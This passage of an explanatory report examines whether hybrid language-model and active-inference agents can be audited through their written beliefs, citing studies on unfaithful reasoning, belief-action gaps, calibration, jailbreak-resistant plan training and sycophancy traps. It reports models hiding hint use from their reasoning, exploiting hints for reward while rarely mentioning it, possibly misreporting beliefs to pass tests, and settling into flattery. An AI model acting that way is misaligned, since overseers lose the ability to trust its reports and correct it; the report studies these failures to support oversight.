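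How serious this is depends on how the hybrid divides the work. In a control layer, the stored numbers do govern the choice. But in Prakki's agent they depend on scores from GPT-4o-mini, and nobody can look up why that model scored an answer 6 rather than 8. When a language model writes the generative model for a separate solver, an auditor can trace a bad choice to a line of code, but not to whatever in the language model produced that line. If the language model also does the inference, even the link between belief and choice is uncertain.

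*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions that written reasoning has to meet. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The last condition rules out rationalisation, where a model takes its answer straight from the prompt and then writes reasoning to match. A written belief state has to meet the same conditions before an auditor can rely on it.

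### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, play a game on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The model has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four moves. The game has only 142 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly. They recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 moves in total.

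The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs in two ways. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also asked the model, in separate queries, questions such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. To infer the agent's preferences, they gave each state a value and adjusted the values to best explain the agent's moves.

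The belief–action gap, R, combines the probes' beliefs with these values:

R = max E(g(s, a′)) − E(g(s, a))

Here a is the move the agent made, and the maximum is over all four possible moves a′. The function g gives the inferred value of the state reached by making a move from state s, and E averages over the states the agent might believe it is in. R is zero if the agent made the best move given its estimated beliefs and preferences.

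Okcu and colleagues compared moves the agent made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make immediately. The first three rows below cover all the moves, and the last two cover states absent from the probes' training data.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
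| Probe correct about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |

Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, although the probes could extract less about its position afterwards. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a clearer internal representation of the grid.

The size of the gap is less certain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the agent preferred. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, which makes the gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 harder to interpret, although it also fell under the other settings they tried.

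In a related four-room world, the same activations predicted the agent's own moves 45.4% of the time and the optimal moves 96% of the time. This suggests the model had the information it needed but did not always use it. But optimal moves are also more regular than the agent's, which makes them easier to predict.

When asked directly about neighbouring walls in 33 states chosen to study failures, the model answered 93.9% of the questions correctly. In three cases the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they show that a correct stated belief doesn't always prevent the corresponding mistake. A separate question can also elicit information that the model didn't use when choosing its action.

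### Changing the text and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the model's moves depend more on the grid or on the reasoning, by pairing the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

Inserting one sentence that claimed the model's second choice was correct could change its move. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had assigned less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually have made. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

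Edits to the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work better.

This result gives some support to proponents of inference in text, because the written reasoning clearly influences the action. It is also a security problem. If the model follows reasoning about the wrong grid even when given the right one, a false sentence in a hybrid's belief state could also redirect the agent, whether by mistake or through an attack.

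The model also tended to state its decisions after it had made them. In 95 runs, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at intervals and forced the model to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model clearly stated a choice in its text, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. Changes in the preferred move also had little to do with corrected beliefs. Of 682 such changes, only 14 came with a change in whether any of the model's six reported beliefs was correct.

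All this comes from one small model on one fixed grid, and larger models may connect beliefs and actions better.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A simpler test compares the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open forecasting questions. The models then bet on the same questions at the market's odds. None bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on something simple like a fair coin, so a failure to understand the rules of betting doesn't explain the results.

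Newer models do better. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. In one query the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another it diagnosed the patient or declined to. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient's condition, also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis.

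Learning the decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task (the researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning). The models therefore had relevant information that their stated probabilities left out. Including the decision reduced the average prediction error by only about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

The strongest evidence against the opacity objection comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). The researchers tested nine models on three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases. In each case, a model answered three questions about how likely something was and made 13 decisions that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number, the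 model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses.

An overseer who asked one of the most capable models for a single probability would have had a good idea of what the model would decide. That probability provided over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from combining the model's other responses. Weaker models were less coherent, and their stated probabilities predicted their decisions less well.

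These tests involved single decisions about yes-or-no facts, which are much simpler than running a laboratory. Even when a stated belief predicts a decision, it may not have caused it, because something else in the model could have produced both. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

Beliefs can also differ between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. An auditor should therefore check the beliefs in the run that will act, since a new run may produce different ones.

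### Reasoning that omits its causes

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it, as they did with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. Some hints invited the model to agree with the user, while others planted the answer in metadata or offered information obtained unethically. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young counted how often the reasoning acknowledged it.

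The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did. Models acknowledged hints that invited agreement with the user only 53.9% of the time, which matters for an assistant whose operator may be wrong. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the classification method.

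It also matters which text the overseer can see. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and leave out many things. Either way, if a hybrid logged only its conclusions, the log would omit much of what influenced them.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied a different failure, in which a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning, then compared the probes with another language model that read only the text.

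On fairly easy questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between their rates of improvement as 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, that model's activations indicated its answer earlier than its text did.

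*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that fit this pattern, in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An overseer may therefore learn more from an agent's written reasoning when the agent works out a complicated plan than when it does something simple. But many dangerous actions, such as deleting a folder or pouring acid down a sink, are simple and need little reasoning.

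### What "avoid spills" means

Preferences written in words raise a further problem because the language model in a hybrid has to interpret them. Suppose a laboratory assistant with the preference "avoid spills" has to transfer a litre of solvent. It can pour the solvent, with a 1% chance of spilling half a litre, or pipette it in small portions, with a 10% chance of spilling a drop.

One reasonable reading is that every spill counts equally and spills should be very rare, so C gives any spill a probability of 0.001. Another is that size matters. C might then give a drop a probability of 0.05 and a large spill a probability of 0.00001. Assume again that the assistant can see exactly what happened, so that only risk counts. For pouring, the first reading gives

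0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

The other risks follow in the same way:

| Policy | Every spill counts equally | Size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0.014 | 0.110 |
| Pipette | 0.367 | 0.021 |

The assistant pours under the first reading and pipettes under the second. Its predictions and its written preference are the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only those couldn't tell which policy it would choose.

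Adding numbers to a written preference doesn't always make its meaning clear. One of Wen's sample preferences is to "maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence". This could mean that the agent should be 95% sure its solution is the simplest, or that it should find a simple solution to 95% of the puzzles.

If the language model translates the sentence into numbers once and separate code does the scoring, a person can look at the 0.001 or the 0.05 and correct it. A model that does the scoring in words interprets the sentence again each time it chooses, and may never write down which interpretation it used.

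The wording of even exact instructions can change their effect. Smolin and Wilder described the same payoffs in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as the costs of two kinds of error, and as a bet. The level of belief at which weaker models acted depended on the description, and was often higher for the bet. The description had little effect on the strongest model. But that model had numbers to follow, so the result may not extend to instructions without them, such as "avoid spills".

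Language models may also have preferences that nobody wrote into C. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' distinction between stated preferences, which a model expresses in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, which show in its choices in concrete situations. How well the two match depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), stated preferences agreed much better with forced choices in concrete situations when models could answer the general questions by saying they had no clear preference. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many did so consistently, and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to around zero or below.

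*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. The models had similar preferences. For example, they favored questions that asked them to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem. These preferences seem harmless, but they could influence how a hybrid's language model ranks policies in words, and an auditor wouldn't find them in C.

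### Enforcing stored beliefs with code

Proponents can reply that a hybrid doesn't depend on the language model acting on its beliefs, because separate code can do the scoring. This reply is sound but limited. Young describes a similar, earlier method for language models, which translates a question into a program and runs it, so the visible steps are the ones that produce the answer. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

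Using code to make an agent act on its beliefs doesn't make those beliefs true. PUMA's beliefs about its clients were wrong about a third of the time, and perfect code would still have acted on them. The guarantee also ends when the language model carries out the chosen policy. If code selects "add base carefully" but the language model writes the pump commands, the language model determines what "carefully" means.

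### Committing to a plan

Another reply is that the model can commit to a plan before it acts, so that people or software can check the action against the plan. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) tested this in *AUDITPLAN*, using ordinary language models without active inference. Before answering, the model writes a short hidden plan in a fixed format. In it, the model labels the request as benign, an attempt to get harmful help or an attempt to extract secret instructions, then states whether it will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists any constraints.

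The training reward depends on both the plan and the answer. In the main part of the reward, a safe answer with a correct plan earns 2 points, a safe answer with a wrong plan loses 0.5, and an unsafe answer after a correct plan loses 2. The model therefore gains little by refusing everything, because it has to identify the threat correctly.

Jampani and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model:

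| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Answer matched plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Reward for the answer only | 20.5% | 15.6% | – |
| Free-form reasoning, then answer | 18.9% | 9.8% | 68.1% |
| Plan, with separate rewards added up | 24.0% | 11.0% | 65.2% |
| Plan, with reward that depends on it | 11.6% | 2.0% | 80.1% |

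With ordinary rewards, the model that wrote a plan was easier to attack than the one trained only on its answers. The improvement came from making the reward depend on the plan, which is good evidence that training can bring stated commitments and behaviour closer together.

The answer still failed to match the plan about one time in five. Only 83% of the plans were in the correct format, which may account for much of the mismatch. The check is also crude, because it compares only the type of answer with the planned action. Jampani and colleagues suggest that software could replace an answer with a standard refusal whenever the plan is to refuse but the answer partly complies.

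Agreement between the plan and the answer doesn't show that the plan controls the answer, since the model might detect an attack and produce both as a result. Jampani and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the plan is faithful to the model's internal workings. A more direct test would be to edit the plan and check whether the answer changes, as Okcu and colleagues did with reasoning.

The experiments also covered only single messages. A hybrid would have to keep its commitments over many steps, while new observations gave it good reasons to change some of them. But if it committed to numerical predictions and preferences, separate code could recompute the scores and block any action that didn't follow from them.

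### Partial visibility

Proponents can also argue that written beliefs, though an imperfect guide, are better than nothing, and some direct evidence supports this. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when an agent that preferred an optimal move was about to switch to a worse one. Adding the agent's reported beliefs to a forecast based on its behaviour raised the score from 0.273 to 0.334, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed large changes in belief, so an overseer has some reason to take written signs of doubt seriously.

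The benefit of reading a model's text could disappear when it is needed most. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An overseer who took the lack of warnings in the text as a sign of safety and relaxed other checks could be worse off than one who had no text to read.

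## Tests of language models: can their stated uncertainty be relied on?

A belief that governs an agent's choices can still do harm if the agent is too confident in it. Proponents want agents to track uncertainty because an agent that knows it is unsure has a reason to look again, wait or ask someone. In expected free energy, that reason is the information gain term, which is close to zero when the agent is nearly certain, so a hybrid that is certain and wrong will go ahead when it should stop.

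This can happen in three ways. The language model may supply inaccurate probabilities, for example for how likely an acidic sample is to give a yellow reading. The agent may update good probabilities incorrectly. Or the possibilities the agent considers may not include the true one, so even a correct update only moves belief from one wrong answer to another.

### Guessing

The usual test of a model's probabilities is calibration, which means that about nine in ten of the claims it rates 90% likely are true. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, distinguish this from coherence, which requires only that the probabilities be consistent with each other. A model that gives 0.7 to "acidic" and 0.4 to "not acidic" is incoherent, because anyone who used those numbers as prices would pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return 1. A model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 for every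 sample is coherent, but it is badly calibrated if only 60% of the samples are acidic.

A related question is whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

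incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Greater factual accuracy evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon (58%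 against 48%) but also guessed more often.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong differs from this rate because it also depends on how many questions the model gets right. For a model that knows a lot, the share can be much lower than the rate. The scores from Artificial Analysis imply that about 4% of the answers Argon gave were wrong, about 7% of Carbon's and about 21% of Opus 5.5's. Models have also improved a lot since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, when even the best gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

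These results don't measure the probabilities that a hybrid would use. The benchmark doesn't require a probability, so a model that guesses might have given 20% if asked how sure it was. A model that declines may have learned to be cautious largely regardless of the question. A hybrid also needs different judgements, such as how often people in this laboratory mislabel bottles, and its code may require a number even when the model would otherwise decline. A rate of 59% is a good reason to check these probabilities before relying on them, and they still need checking when the rate is 4%.

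### An overconfident likelihood

A single bad number can be enough to keep an agent from asking for help. Suppose a laboratory assistant has to dispose of a bottle. It gives a probability of 0.2 that the bottle holds acid and 0.8 that it holds a harmless buffer solution. The label reads "buffer". In this laboratory, 90% of buffer bottles have that label, and so do 10% of acid bottles, because people reuse them. The correct belief that the bottle holds acid is therefore

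(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

Pouring acid down the sink would be a loss of 100, treating buffer as acid would be a loss of 5, and asking a person would be a loss of 0.5. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best option is to pour, with an expected loss of 2.7. A reliable answer would remove that loss, so under the rule that compares the value of an answer with the loss from asking, the assistant asks.

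Now suppose the language model supplies the figure for mislabelled acid and puts it at 0.1% instead of 10%. The belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0003

An answer is now worth only about 0.03, so the assistant pours without asking. Scoring the question by information gain doesn't help, because the gain also falls, from 0.124 to 0.0026. The update is correct, anyone can inspect the belief, and the code acts on it as written. The only fault is one observation probability in A. A smaller error could also cause this, because with these losses the assistant stops asking once the language model's figure drops below about 1.8%.

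Accurate figures can lead to the same mistake if the agent counts evidence twice. Suppose the stock list also says "buffer", but only because somebody copied the word from the label. If the assistant treats the list as independent evidence with the same likelihoods, its belief in acid drops from 0.027 to 0.003. An answer is then worth 0.31, and again the assistant doesn't ask.

Language models sometimes supply extreme likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reran psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one of them, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. In a hybrid, a zero would be worse than 0.1%, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and a hypothesis that reaches zero stays there whatever the agent sees next.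 Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but it would have to be above 1.8% to make the assistant with the bottle ask.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

In another of those experiments, both models gave final probabilities close to those Bayes' rule produces from their own stated priors and likelihoods. Other researchers have found larger errors in updating, and the results depend heavily on whether the model can work out the answer.

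One common measure is the correlation between changes in a model's beliefs and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) applied it to five families of models that had learned only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games where players must infer hidden information. As the games went on, the updates became smaller and the correlation fell, both for the beliefs that models stated and for those that researchers read from their internal activity. An agent like this gives too little weight to late evidence, which would be a serious weakness in a long task, where a warning may arrive near the end.

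In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models weighed evidence for a prosecution or a defence over three rounds. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct ones, but all the models departed from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

Letting a model reason at length and run code works much better. Filbry and colleagues tested this in two settings. One is a game of Twenty Questions about animals, with no fixed list of animals or questions. The other, ProteinWorld, uses made-up classes of protein and made-up experiments to measure them. Its names and probabilities are new each time, so a model can't answer from memory. The researchers can calculate the correct belief after every experiment or, in the harder version, where no simple formula gives it, closely approximate it by simulation.

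Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact correct beliefs when a formula existed, and they stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they also came close to the right answer in cases that had no formula. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the software researchers built to force language models to update correctly may no longer be necessary.

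That weakens one argument for hybrids, since a language model that can run Python can apply Bayes' rule without an active inference layer. A separate solver still ensures that the calculation happens at every step and that its result affects the decision, whereas a language model alone might skip it while working on something else. Neither arrangement makes the input probabilities more accurate. In ProteinWorld, the researchers specify the probabilities that determine the right answer, but a laboratory assistant would have to find out how often acid is mislabelled.

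### Agents that stop learning from answers

Training can also teach an agent to ignore information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on tasks that required asking questions, and rewarded them only for the final result. In one task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. The researchers distinguished the skill of choosing queries that bring in new information from that of tracking beliefs, which means moving towards the right answer once the information arrives.

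During training, the agents earned more reward, but their belief tracking improved only slightly and their choice of queries stayed the same or got worse. To test how much the patient's answers mattered, the researchers replaced all of them with "Unknown". This cut the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training and from 61 to 55.5 after training, so the answers contributed about half as much after training. The agent also became more stubborn, as a measure of how consistently it kept to its beliefs rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

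Zou and colleagues explain this with a loop they call information self-locking. A good question earns credit only if the agent uses the answer, and an agent can't practise using answers if its questions bring in nothing. They prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that for an agent weak in both skills a small training step of size η improves them by roughly no more than

- choosing queries: η α C
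- tracking beliefs: η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

Here *I* measures how informative the agent's queries are, *C* measures how well it tracks beliefs, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If *C* is close to zero, the agent barely learns to ask better questions, however long its conversations are. If *I* is also close to zero, it barely learns to use the answers either.

The experiment supports this explanation. Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions the same but used a stronger method, such as a fixed rule or a leading model, to update its beliefs. The quality of the questions then correlated much more strongly with reward, which indicates that the agent had asked good questions but used the answers poorly.

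A hybrid whose code calculates information gain avoids half of this problem, because it doesn't have to learn from reward which questions are worth asking. But if a language model does the updating, the hybrid can still ask a good question and ignore the answer. An overseer who sees sensible questions in the log might wrongly assume that the agent is using the answers. The overseer can easily test this by replacing the answers with "Unknown", or with their opposites, and checking whether the agent behaves differently. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so larger models may be less prone to the problem.

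### When the truth is missing from the model

Even an agent that asks, listens and updates perfectly can go wrong if it can't represent the truth. *Epistemic Traps* analyses how such an agent settles into bad behaviour. In its example of flattery, users approve of 80% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. An agent that could learn both rates would be honest, but the agent in the example assumes that they add up to 100%, because its model treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale.

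If the agent always flatters, it sees 70% approval, infers that honest answers would get only 30%, and keeps flattering. If it is always honest, it sees 80% approval, infers that flattery would get only 20%, and stays honest. Each habit produces evidence that seems to justify it. An agent that mixes the two drifts towards permanent flattery if it flatters in more than 60% of its answers, and towards honesty if it flatters in fewer.

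Lower approval rates make the agent unstable instead. If users approve of 40% of honest answers and 30% of flattering ones, each habit makes the other look better, so the agent keeps switching between them even though honesty is more popular. Under this model, honesty is the only lasting outcome when users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of flattering ones.

The paper's analysis of risk is closer to what worries people about hybrids. Its own case is an agent that deceives people and may be caught, but the same mathematics applies to a laboratory assistant choosing between a fast procedure and a slow one. Say the fast procedure is worth 10 if it works and −90 if it causes a spill, and the slow one is always worth 8. The fast one is worth choosing only if the chance of a spill is below

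(10 − 8) / (10 + 90) = 0.02

The true chance is 5%, so the assistant should work slowly. But suppose its model allows only values between 0.1% and 1%, perhaps because the language model that wrote it treated higher values as absurd. However many spills the assistant sees, its estimate can't exceed 1%. That is below the 2% threshold, so it keeps choosing the fast procedure. Larger penalties would change its behaviour only if they lowered the threshold below the assistant's estimate.

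Widening the range to 10% lets the assistant's estimate reach 5% after enough spills, and the assistant then switches to the slow procedure. Once it switches, it stops gathering evidence about the fast procedure, and the theory allows it to return to a more hopeful belief and try that procedure again. This seems most likely in a system that loses its earlier records, as a language model may when a new session begins. Only a range entirely above 2% rules out the fast procedure for good, but an assistant with that range would also refuse to work fast in a laboratory where it was safe to do so.

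*Epistemic Traps* also reports behavioural experiments on models from six families, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers mapped how behaviour depended on the rewards and found, as they had predicted, that models behaved safely only in narrow regions surrounded by large areas of stable misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that the theory describes what such models do, but weaker evidence about why, since a model could behave this way without having a single internal scale for honesty and agreement. Several of the models were also the small, cheap versions in their families.

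An explicit generative model lets designers see the range and change it, but they still have to notice that the 1% ceiling is too low. Pinductor's check against recorded runs could catch the mistake if the recordings included enough spills.

### Correcting the numbers

The most direct remedy is recalibration. Engineers compare the language model's stated probabilities with known outcomes, then fit a correction. If 10% of the labels to which the model assigned a 0.1% chance of error were wrong, the software replaces 0.1% with 10%. Engineers have long done this with other kinds of classifier. The correction tends to work only when new cases resemble those used to fit it.

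Rare dangers are a harder case. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a thousand records will contain about one example, which is too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. Recalibration also cannot supply information that a stated probability leaves out, and Yamin and colleagues found such missing information in all their tests of medical diagnosis.

### Learning from outcomes

An active inference agent can also correct its likelihoods as it works, by treating the language model's number as a starting point. Suppose the designer gives the figure of 0.1% the same weight as 10 observed bottles. People then check 50 acid bottles and find "buffer" labels on five. The new estimate is

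(10 × 0.001 + 5) / (10 + 50) ≈ 0.084

This estimate is well above 1.8%, so the assistant starts asking again. If the designer had given the language model's figure the weight of 1,000 bottles, the estimate would be 0.6% and the assistant would still pour. Someone has to decide, before the evidence comes in, how far to trust the language model.

Overconfidence also creates a trap much like the one with flattery. The assistant learns about mislabelled acid only when someone checks what a bottle contains, and an overconfident assistant never asks for a check. The acid goes down the sink, and nobody records the mistake. A sensible precaution is to check some bottles at random, whatever the assistant believes.

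Training the language model itself on outcomes has given mixed results. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Gemma-2 9B, a small model, to recommend flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user wanted. One copy of the model learned from the user's true choices, and the other from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule. The program is sometimes wrong because it has little information about the user in the early rounds.

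On new cases, the copy trained on the program matched the program's answers 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on the true answers, though this measure naturally favours the first copy. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30, which is the more useful result for safety. True answers show what was right, but not how unsure a model should have been beforehand. However, both copies put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did. The method also needs a program that can already calculate the right degree of belief, which designers have for invented flights but not for most of what a hybrid would do.

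Zou and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy. During training, they mark each question by whether it brought in new information, and each update by whether it raised the agent's confidence in the right answer. The training shifts credit from the bad steps to the good ones without changing the final reward. With both kinds of mark, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 21.3 to 42.3 on a hard troubleshooting task and from 18.3 to 80.3 on one version of a task about inferring preferences. The method beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. Marking the updates requires knowing the right answer during training, and none of the tasks measured harm, but this is the best evidence here that developers can train an agent to keep taking in new information.

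### "None of these"

Suppose the assistant believes that a bottle holds buffer with probability 0.8 and acid with probability 0.2, when it actually holds a solvent. A sensor detects solvent fumes, which have a probability of 0.001 under either hypothesis. Bayes' rule leaves the beliefs unchanged, because the evidence is equally unlikely under both. When the list of hypotheses is wrong in this way, designers can add one that stands for everything they left out.

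Now give "none of these" a starting probability of 0.02, and suppose that fumes have a probability of 0.1 if it is true. After the reading, its probability is

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

The assistant now has a good reason to call someone. The 0.1 is hard to choose, though, because "none of these" makes no definite predictions. If the language model also sets that figure at 0.001, the extra hypothesis leaves the probability at 0.02.

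Support for this remedy is mainly theoretical. In *Epistemic Traps*, reckless behaviour stops being a stable habit once the agent's model includes high enough risks, although the agent may still return to it occasionally. A language model can also propose new hypotheses as it goes along. In the Twenty Questions game, Filbry and colleagues had the list of candidate animals filtered and extended every round, which they note departs from strict Bayesian updating.

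Active inference offers a further safeguard that needs no extra hypothesis. If the list doesn't include "none of these", the sensor reading has a surprise of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, so variational free energy is at least that high. An agent that computes free energy gets a warning that nothing on its list explains what it sees, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Designers could have the agent stop and call a person whenever free energy is unusually high. The mislabelled bottle wouldn't trigger this warning, because the assistant expected to see a "buffer" label.

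## Deployed systems and safety testing at scale

A record of commercial use would be valuable evidence about the safety of a hybrid agent, because paying customers bring problems that researchers do not anticipate when they design experiments. VERSES, the company most closely associated with active inference, brought a product to market, but it was not clearly a hybrid and did not last long.

### What VERSES sold

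VERSES launched Genius in April 2025 and aimed it at financial institutions and asset managers. The deployment is very small by the standards of commercial AI. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports revenue of $417,932 from Genius contracts and subscriptions for the last three months of 2025, against a net loss of $5.48 million.

VERSES AI's product page for Genius describes tools for building probabilistic models, including POMDPs and networks of causes and effects. The software learns from new data and attaches a confidence score to each prediction. The listed features don't include a language model. A customer could have connected one, though, since the company says Genius agents can act as an interface to other AI systems. Even a perfect safety record for Genius would therefore have been evidence mainly about active inference alone.

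VERSES AI says in its *R&D Overview* that explicit labels make its agents' decisions "auditable by design", and it lists "intrinsic safety" as a benefit of the approach. The claim about auditing is plausible for a small model in which a person has named every variable. The claim of intrinsic safety needs much more support than the company gives it. VERSES argues that its agents will interact more safely because they understand and model each other, but an agent can also use a good model of others to manipulate them. The company offers no test results for either claim, and it doesn't report how often predictions with a given confidence score came true.

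The product page also advertises "self-directed goal setting". This may just be marketing language for choosing subgoals. But if agents do set their own goals, a customer could not tell what an agent was pursuing by reading its original preferences.

### A test of game playing

VERSES submitted one system, its game-playing agent AXIOM, for outside review, giving the code and mathematical proofs to the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics. *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) compared the agent with DreamerV3 on ten simple two-dimensional games, with ten runs of each. AXIOM earned a higher average reward in seven games and needed less than half as much training time per step in eight.

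This is reasonable evidence that AXIOM learns such games efficiently. It is not evidence about safety, because the reviewers measured only reward, speed and the number of steps needed to learn. AXIOM also contains no language model.

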